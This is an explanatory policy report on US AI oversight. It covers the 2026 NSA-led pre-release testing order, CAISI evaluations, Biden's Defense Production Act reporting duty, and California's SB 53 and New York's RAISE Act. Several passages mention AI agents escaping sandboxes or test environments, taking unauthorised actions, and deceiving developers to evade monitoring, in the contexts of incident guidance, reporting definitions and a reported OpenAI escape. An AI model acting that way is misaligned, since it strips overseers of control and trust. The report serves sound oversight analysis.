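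CAISI's evaluation of the DeepSeek model is careful, and an outsider can follow most of it. But CAISI needed no agreement or special access, because DeepSeek had already published the model. The later assessments that NIST lists are also of Chinese models (Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3). The public can therefore read in detail how the government rates China's released models, but much less about what it finds in unreleased American ones.

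### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Officials then argued over who should test such models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds. Trump's order of 2 June gave the spy agencies much of what they wanted. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the order's text was nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May.

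Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) contains the testing programme. The order gave three agencies 60 days to set it up: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They had to consult several other officials, including the director of NIST, but the order does not name CAISI.

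The agencies' first task is to develop classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold depends on what a model can do, which avoids the main weakness of training-compute thresholds, but the agencies can't apply it until the model exists. Because it covers only cyber ability, it would miss a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens.

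The director of the NSA then decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. The agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model did. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who objects that a company can decline to join the programme but can't refuse the label. He is formally correct, but the NSA would have trouble testing an unreleased model that the company refused to share, so the label matters mainly for companies that cooperate and for models already on the market.

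The next part is a voluntary framework that lets a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early, partly so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure

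The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. For example, a company might finish training a model in June, use it internally all summer, give it to selected banks and utilities on 1 October and sell it to everyone in November. Government access would then begin on 1 September at the earliest, two months before the public release but after a summer in which the model may have written much of the company's code. If the company never releases the model, the 30-day period doesn't start.

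The first item on the list could involve the government much earlier, because a developer could ask about a model that is still training. Officials would presumably need to test a checkpoint to answer. Section 3 therefore leaves room for monitoring during development if a company wants it.

The section ends with a provision that it must not be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under another clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company whose review lasted 45 days instead of the 30 stated in the order could not sue on that basis.

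### The August framework

The White House presented the finished framework to leading AI companies on 4 August, and the companies at the meeting agreed to it. The White House decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders know about it mostly from people familiar with the discussions. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) brings together their accounts, which describe covered models as closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

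Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, not early checkpoints. This makes sense for a release decision, because a checkpoint may be weaker than the finished model, and testing it could waste time on flaws that the company would have fixed anyway. But testing this late also gives up most of the earlier monitoring that the order allowed.

The White House told major developers in August that the framework also leaves out open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). In Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says the administration wants American open models to become a top choice worldwide, so it may not want to slow them down.

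The exclusion of open-weight models is the hardest part of the framework to defend on security grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release, but nobody can take back parameters that thousands of people have downloaded, so pre-release testing is more valuable for open models. One argument for the exclusion is that the open models that most worry US officials come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are very unlikely to volunteer them to an American intelligence agency. CAISI can test those models as soon as they are released. The exclusion has a potential drawback for American open-weight developers, some of whom told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

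During the review, the government is to hold submitted models in high-security environments and log all access to them. Nolan quotes an Axios report that "employees would be limited from accessing models" and reads this as a limit on the company's own staff. If so, it would be a rare federal restriction on internal use, and an odd one, because a company could use its model freely for six months, stop for up to 30 days while officials tested it, and then start again. The phrase could also refer to government employees who handle the submitted copy, in which case the framework would not restrict internal use.

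### Which releases have changed

The government intervened in two releases in June, while officials were still writing the framework. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, but in practice the public lost all access to the models. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that the shutdown lasted 19 days. According to Defense One, parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5.

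Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it released the models on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says that OpenAI acted under pressure and that the government vetted the partners. Sam Altman publicly called the delay "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the models broadly, and OpenAI released them to the public that month.

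Neither case is an example of the August framework in use. Three weeks after the White House meeting, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to "all the models", but did not say whether any company had given it an unreleased one. Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational. CAISI has continued its own reviews, but there is no public list of them, so outsiders can learn that the government examined a model only if a company or an official tells them.

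### Is the scheme voluntary?

Critics from several political camps say the administration has in effect created a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest version of this argument. It points out that Trump signed an order ruling out licensing, his Commerce Department then shut down Anthropic's models, and two weeks later OpenAI delayed its own launch because officials asked. On this view, OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually argues for lighter regulation, also calls the arrangement "de facto licensing".

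The legal analysis partly supports the other side. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme without a statute, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. Export controls are a doubtful substitute. The Harvard Law Review finds the theory that letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export strained, partly because a model's future outputs do not exist yet. Commerce could have put model parameters on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered them came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

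A weak legal basis protects a company only if the company is willing to go to court. A lawsuit could take months, and a frontier model can lose much of its commercial value in that time. A company that wants government contracts may be reluctant to sue. The law firm Ropes & Gray also expects pressure from voluntary schemes, because when most large developers take part, doing so can become the standard of care, and those that stay out may suffer in reputation.

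The critics have the stronger argument about release dates. A company that planned an open launch but held a restricted one because officials asked did not choose freely in any ordinary sense. But the evidence is two cases in one month, and one involved a company already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

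The pressure also applies only at release. Export controls can take a model off the market, and a request can delay a launch, but neither lets officials see what a company is training or how it uses a model it hasn't announced. A licensing system for releases, whether open or disguised, would leave most of development unchanged.

### Secrecy and its reasons

There is a good case for keeping some of this secret. If the government published its hacking benchmarks, developers could train their models on them, and the scores would no longer be a good measure of hacking ability. Publishing the tests may also reveal which weaknesses in American networks the government worries about. The NSA knows more about such weaknesses than any civilian agency. De Mooy, one of the framework's sharper critics, concedes that security review before release is reasonable in principle.

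She objects that the administration has kept more than the tests secret. She points to export controls on encryption and computer hardware, where the government published thresholds that companies could check themselves but kept its assessment methods classified. AI review could work the same way. She would have the government publish the kinds of capability that trigger review, the criteria for trusted partners, and yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If the review period expired, the company could release its model unless the government cited a legal authority for stopping it.

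The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects instead that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. However, the extra step would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review.

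Outside checks are more important because the NSA wants to use these models as well as test them. Defense One cites *New York Times* reporting that the NSA is already trying out Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that wants early access to the best hacking model for its own work has a reason to call many models "covered", and perhaps less reason to demand that the company make the model worse at hacking.

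In a letter of 26 June to two of Trump's senior technology officials, Senator Ted Budd cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's role and accepted the security concerns, but he argued that CAISI's published work had helped companies avoid unsafe Chinese models and asked that it continue "to the extent possible". Any ban was no longer total by 23 July, when NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), a joint evaluation with the British government's testers.

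The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained so on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the testing, "where it can be seen and questioned". The administration could meet many of these objections without moving the testing to another agency, by publishing the framework and keeping the tests classified. Companies need to know the rules to follow them, and it is difficult to see what an enemy would learn from how long a review may last.

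### Guidance for incidents during training

In October the federal testers did address model development, but only with advice. The day after the Super Intelligence Force's first meeting, CAISI published NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits. A model breaking out of a test environment would count if it acted by itself, but not if a hacker had instructed it to.

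The practices cover an incident from preparation to reporting. A company should build technical controls, watch for unexpected activity, and check that its monitoring works. If an incident occurs, it should keep the evidence, shut the activity down, and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume. It should then coordinate with those affected, notify the government, and share information publicly.

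If companies followed the ninth practice, notifying the government, officials would hear about some problems months before a model reached the 30-day review. But companies would not need to report a dangerous ability that caused no incident.

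## The US duty to report training runs, 2023 to 2025

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023, required large AI developers to tell the federal government about planned training runs and about dangerous abilities, even if no incident had occurred. President Trump revoked this requirement less than 15 months later. No other federal requirement has covered training itself.

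### Who had to report, and what

The order, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to impose the duty on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models. These are large general-purpose models that are, or could easily become, very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its public version had safeguards against such uses.

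Until Commerce set other technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The 400-billion-parameter model described earlier, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would not have been covered. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because even a fairly small one could help someone design a pathogen.

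Companies above the threshold had to report on three subjects:

- current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they protected these from theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and what the company had done to reduce the danger

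NIST was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software flaws, influencing events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests, however. A company that had never checked whether its model could copy itself had nothing to report about that ability, which gave companies a small incentive not to check.

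A separate duty applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, whether or not they trained models on it. They had to report where it was and how much computing power it had. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, on machines in one data centre with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. At full speed, such a cluster reaches the model threshold in

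10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real training runs reach only part of a cluster's theoretical speed, and at 40% of that speed the run would take about 29 days. Officials would therefore have learned from the cluster reports which owners could train a reportable model within weeks, including those that had announced no plans to do so.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. This requirement relied on the president's emergency economic powers, while the duties on developers and cluster owners relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War.

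### Why Commerce used the Defense Production Act

A president needs a statute to make private companies report training runs, and Congress had not passed one for frontier AI. The Biden administration relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president broad powers over industry for national defense. Under Title I, the government can force companies to accept its contracts and prioritize them. Biden used only the much milder Title VII, which lets the government gather information (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*).

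Title VII allows the government to require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security had long used this power to survey defense suppliers, so it already had the staff and procedures to survey AI companies.

The bureau explained its reasoning in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Makers of military aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need frontier models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know who was building these models, whether they worked reliably, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The bureau asked about dangerous capabilities because the government also had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

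Republicans and free-market groups objected to the duty. At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that Congress had meant the Defense Production Act for securing munitions in wartime, and that the country was not at war. Raimondo answered with other examples of the Act's use, such as semiconductors, according to *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), published by Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that opposed the duty. The Mercatus Center also criticised using a Cold War law for AI testing and reporting.

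Two weeks after Biden signed the order, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation asked the Department of Commerce for records on the legal basis of the reporting duty. The department acknowledged the request the next day (Department of Commerce, 2023). The foundation sued for the records in January 2024, but it did not ask the judge to decide whether the duty was lawful (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, *AFPF v. Dept of Commerce*, 2024).

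Obernolte's point about wartime is weaker than it sounds, because the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Both Trump and Biden used the Act against COVID-19, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. A better objection is that the Act lets the government study an industry, while a permanent duty to hand over safety results looks more like regulating one. Courts are sceptical when an agency claims broad authority from ambiguous wording, a principle that Rozenshtein applies to Title I. But reporting is a far smaller demand than a forced contract, and Title VII explicitly mentions reports. No court decided the question, but the government would probably have won a case about a single survey and had more trouble defending quarterly reports with no end date.

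### The survey and the quarterly rule

In January 2024 Raimondo announced at a Stanford event that Commerce would use the Act to make companies report large training runs and safety tests. In *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), Akin Gump expected the reports to cover some of AI companies' most sensitive projects. On 26 January, two days before the order's deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models.

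Little else about the reports is public. The proposed rule refers to "companies that completed the survey" but does not name them or give their number. The Act generally forbids officials to publish the answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. Eight months after sending the survey, the bureau estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, a range too wide to show what it had learned. It also noted that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". Officials may therefore have learned more from the survey about companies' plans than about existing models.

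The survey was a one-off, but the order called for information "on an ongoing basis". On 9 September 2024 the bureau announced a proposed rule to make reporting routine. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez described the rule as an extension of the bureau's defense surveys. The proposal kept most of the order's terms but changed several details.

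| | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Over 10^26 operations per model | Over 10^26 operations per training run |
| Biological models | Over 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Clusters | 10^20 operations per second, network over 100 Gbit/s, one data centre | Over 10^20 operations per second, network over 300 Gbit/s |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |
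| Subjects | Training, weights, red-team results | The same, plus other safety and national security information |

A company would email the bureau each quarter if it was conducting a large training run or planned one within six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would then have 14 days to complete any incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an answer. After its last large run, a company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

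The rule would have given officials plenty of warning about runs planned months ahead but much less about those planned at short notice. A company that decided in March to start a large run on 1 September would have had to notify the bureau by 15 April, because that notice covered plans up to 15 October. If the bureau sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would have arrived by 31 May, three months before the run began. A company that decided on 20 April to start a run in May could have waited until 15 July to report it, and by then a run of several weeks might have been over.

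The change from counting operations per model to counting them per run could have left some models unreported. The proposed rule defines training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't explain whether a company must add separate runs together. A model that used 7 × 10^25 operations in its main run and 5 × 10^25 in a later one would exceed the order's threshold, but neither run alone would exceed the rule's. The bureau also dropped the requirement that a cluster's machines be in one data centre, which might have extended the duty to companies that link several sites.

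The workload was a weak argument against the rule, since the bureau estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined. Even if only 15 companies reported, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. The choice of threshold was more controversial. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation to using computation to decide who reports. The bureau could have adjusted the threshold, since the order required Commerce to update it regularly.

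### What officials could do with a report

Companies had to describe their plans to the government, but they did not need approval for them, and the duty gave the government no power to halt a training run. If a red-team test showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the company had to report the result and any measures it had taken. Section 4.2 did not require the company to take such measures or to delay training or release.

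Companies wrote the reports themselves, and the order also gave officials no access to the models and no right to test a checkpoint. The Defense Production Act allows officials to inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony, but section 4.2 used only the Act's power to require information. The maximum fine for refusing was $10,000, which was trivial for a company that could afford a training run of this size.

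The bureau wanted the reports to help it judge whether the government should "stimulate development" of these models, invest in the defense industry, or act against theft and misuse. It did not present the reports mainly as a way to restrain developers. An official who learned in May that a company had poor security for its September run could have called the company, warned the Pentagon or begun work on a new rule, but could not have stopped the run without some other legal power.

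The duty had one advantage over testing before release: it didn't depend on a release. A company that trained a model above the threshold and kept it for its own staff would still have had to report on the training, the protection of the weights and any test results, but not on what the model did inside the company. The bureau proposed a fourth subject, which included "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". This was broad enough for officials to ask about internal use, but the rule never took effect.

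### Revocation and what followed

Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Public comments on the quarterly rule had closed 101 days earlier, and Commerce had not finalised it. The rule seems to have lapsed without a formal decision. A tracker of Federal Register documents lists the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) only as a proposal, and the rule is not among Commerce's completed actions in the federal *Regulatory Reform Report* for fiscal 2025. Its absence from that report is weak evidence, because an abandoned proposal might not count as a completed action.

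The export rule that Commerce dropped in May 2025 used the same 10^26 threshold for a different purpose. Published days before Biden left office, it required a licence to export the weights of closed models above that threshold, and officials would normally have refused one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule would have restricted where finished models could go, but the government would not have learned from it about training runs in progress. Commerce announced the repeal two days before companies had to comply with parts of the rule, as Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports.

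No later federal measure has replaced the duty to report training runs. Executive Order 14409 lets developers choose whether to consult the government about models under development. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, and leaves it to Congress to consider whether testing should be compulsory.

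In February 2026 the Trump administration's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein thinks the threat probably concerned Title I, and finds it ironic that Republicans had called Biden's much milder reporting duty "overreach". Biden's order makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all. But Hegseth wanted a product for the military, and his demand would not have required any company to tell officials what it was training.

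A president who wanted training reports again could order another survey under Title VII of the Defense Production Act without a new AI law, provided Congress keeps that power in force. Most of the Act's powers lapsed in October and November 2025 and were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend them to 2031 and raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000. At least part of the Act seems to have remained in force after the September deadline, since the administration announced in October that it would use the Act to increase fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, 2026).

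## California and New York: reports on models used inside companies

Since President Trump revoked the requirement to report training runs, no federal law has required companies to tell the government about models they use only internally. California has such a law, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to the few companies large enough to build frontier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California. California officials can therefore require companies to provide some information that the Super Intelligence Force can only request.

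California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 dropped both requirements and relies mostly on disclosure.

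### What SB 53 requires

The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into separate runs. The federal rule proposed in 2024 might have allowed that. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, describes as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

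A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects the weights of unreleased models and governs internal use. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a short reason, within 30 days, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. The state doesn't write or approve the framework, but a company that breaks its own framework now breaks the law, whereas such commitments were once voluntary.

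When a company releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the system card companies already publish can serve as this report. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why and keep the full version for five years.

All of this depends on how the law defines catastrophic risk. It must be a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A company can lawfully leave a risk of 30 deaths or $500 million in damage out of its reports.

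### Which incidents companies must report

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that also handles wildfires and earthquakes. If the incident poses an imminent threat, they must tell law enforcement or another suitable authority within 24 hours, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains in its analysis of the bill. There are four kinds of incident:

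- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The fourth kind of incident, which involves deception, is the only one that doesn't require harm. KQED omits it when it describes the duty as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", a limit that IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes from New York's matching definition. The exception is sensible because companies run such tests to find deception, and having to report every case they found would punish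 them for testing.

The first three kinds are much harder to defend as a basis for monitoring. Under SB 53, a company would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen the weights of the world's best model if nobody had yet been hurt. It also would not have to report an agent that escaped during training and did $20 million of damage to another company's systems, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. The emergency office decided that OpenAI's Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold either.

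Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the bill seemed to "leave gaping holes" in what the state would learn about serious cyberattacks (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). At the same hearing, Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, said that one of the models in Anthropic's own incidents that summer was not a frontier model, and asked whether the computing threshold should be lowered.

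### What a summary of internal use shows

The duty that goes furthest into development requires a large developer to send the emergency office "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its frontier models internally. Cal OES's web page for the reporting portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, quotes the clause. The developer sends a summary every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and gives the office in writing.

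The company in the earlier example finishes a model in January and sells it in September. Under SB 53, it might send summaries at the end of March and the end of June, months before the public hears of the model. If it chose a six-month schedule, it would send only the June summary. Even that would arrive before most American officials would otherwise hear anything about the model. The company must keep sending summaries even if it never sells the model.

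An official can learn from the summary whether the company has assessed the risks of using its own models internally, and what it concluded. Comparing summaries over time may reveal more. For example, if a company reports low risk in March and describes a new system for monitoring its agents in June, something has probably changed, and the official can ask what. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that gives a false reassurance risks breaking it.

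A summary can leave a great deal out, though, because the clause does not list what it must contain. A company could skip most of Charnock and colleagues' questions about internal use, such as how long a model runs without a person steering it. Suppose AI agents make 1,000 changes to a company's training code in a quarter and engineers check 100 of them. The company could write that "experts review significant changes", which might be true, and the official would have no way of knowing that 900 went unread.

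The word "any" is another weakness, because a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The framework partly makes up for this, because it has to say how the company handles the risks of internal use. A company that promised quarterly assessments in its framework and then skipped them would be breaking the law, although someone would have to notice that they were missing.

The law requires the emergency office to set up one mechanism for receiving incident reports and another for receiving the confidential summaries, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). But the office can't check these documents for itself, because the law gives it no right to see the full assessment behind a summary, question the staff who wrote it, enter the company or test the model. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, with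 a summary for the Attorney General, but the legislature deleted that requirement.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage risk while government bodies verify their claims. So far the law relies much more on trust than on verification. The report also says that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

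### Penalties and whistleblowers

Only California's Attorney General can enforce the disclosure duties, and the civil penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and much less for the leading ones. The EU's fines can reach 3% of revenue. A company would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about California's penalty.

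Officials can't see inside the companies, so they depend heavily on employees to report problems. SB 53 forbids a developer to silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An employee who sues successfully over retaliation can recover attorney's fees.

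Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection. The bill's drafting history supports this criticism. An earlier version protected "an employee", while the final one protects "a covered employee", which the law limits to people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the training team who noticed that nobody was reviewing the agents' code might not qualify.

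The law also limits who can receive a protected disclosure. A covered employee can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Oddly, the list leaves out the emergency office, which receives the summaries and would know best whether an employee's account contradicted one. California's older, more general whistleblower law may protect some of these people, but it concerns violations of law, and a model can be frightening without breaking the law.

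### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. She thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

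The December version of the RAISE Act was in some ways stronger on monitoring than the amended one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that companies would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and Attorney General. The amendments that aligned the act with California's law seem to have removed the audit requirement. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

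The remaining differences are mostly about who receives the reports and how quickly.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Ordinary deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Large developers, by 1 January 2027 |
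| Enforcement | Attorney General | The new office and the Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A company that discovers an incident on 1 March has until 16 March to tell California but only until 4 March to tell New York. Most companies that fall under one law will also fall under the other, so they will probably follow New York's 72-hour deadline in both states.

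New York also chose a different kind of agency, the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and is used to companies that are reluctant to disclose information. Its new office has two reporting channels, like California's, and can write rules to implement the act. Those rules could specify what a summary of internal use must contain, which would fix one of the main faults of the California version without a new law. The office still couldn't go into a company and test a model, because the amended act doesn't provide for that.

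### What the state offices did in 2026

California's emergency office gave the work to its Cybersecurity Integration Center, which opened a secure portal where companies and the public can file reports. The office has begun to acquire some expertise, and Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined it. But the centre also helps protect the state's more than 1,300 water districts from hackers, and officials there spent much of the August hearing on that.

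Jonathan Snow, who runs the office's homeland security division, said at the hearing that his staff had briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties after the summer's incidents and were drafting procedures for extreme cases. He expected the internal-use summaries to help the centre spot patterns that attackers might exploit. This use is reasonable but rather narrow, because the summaries are meant to address catastrophes.

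Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had come through the portal. Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number. He acknowledged that the state knew about the summer's incidents because the companies had disclosed them voluntarily. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

The public can't settle the question, because the law exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records act. An official account should come in 2027, when the emergency office must start publishing a report on the incidents reported to it, according to LAist. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI breach, but there seems to have been no penalty under SB 53 so far.

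New York's office was still hiring in 2026 and had less to do, since its law was not yet in force. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the appointment on 21 September, a little over three months before companies' duties begin. The office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that it opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced her own unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

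Small offices could learn more from the reports by sharing them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that New York send confidential safety reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. Officials could then at least notice if a company had given two states different accounts.

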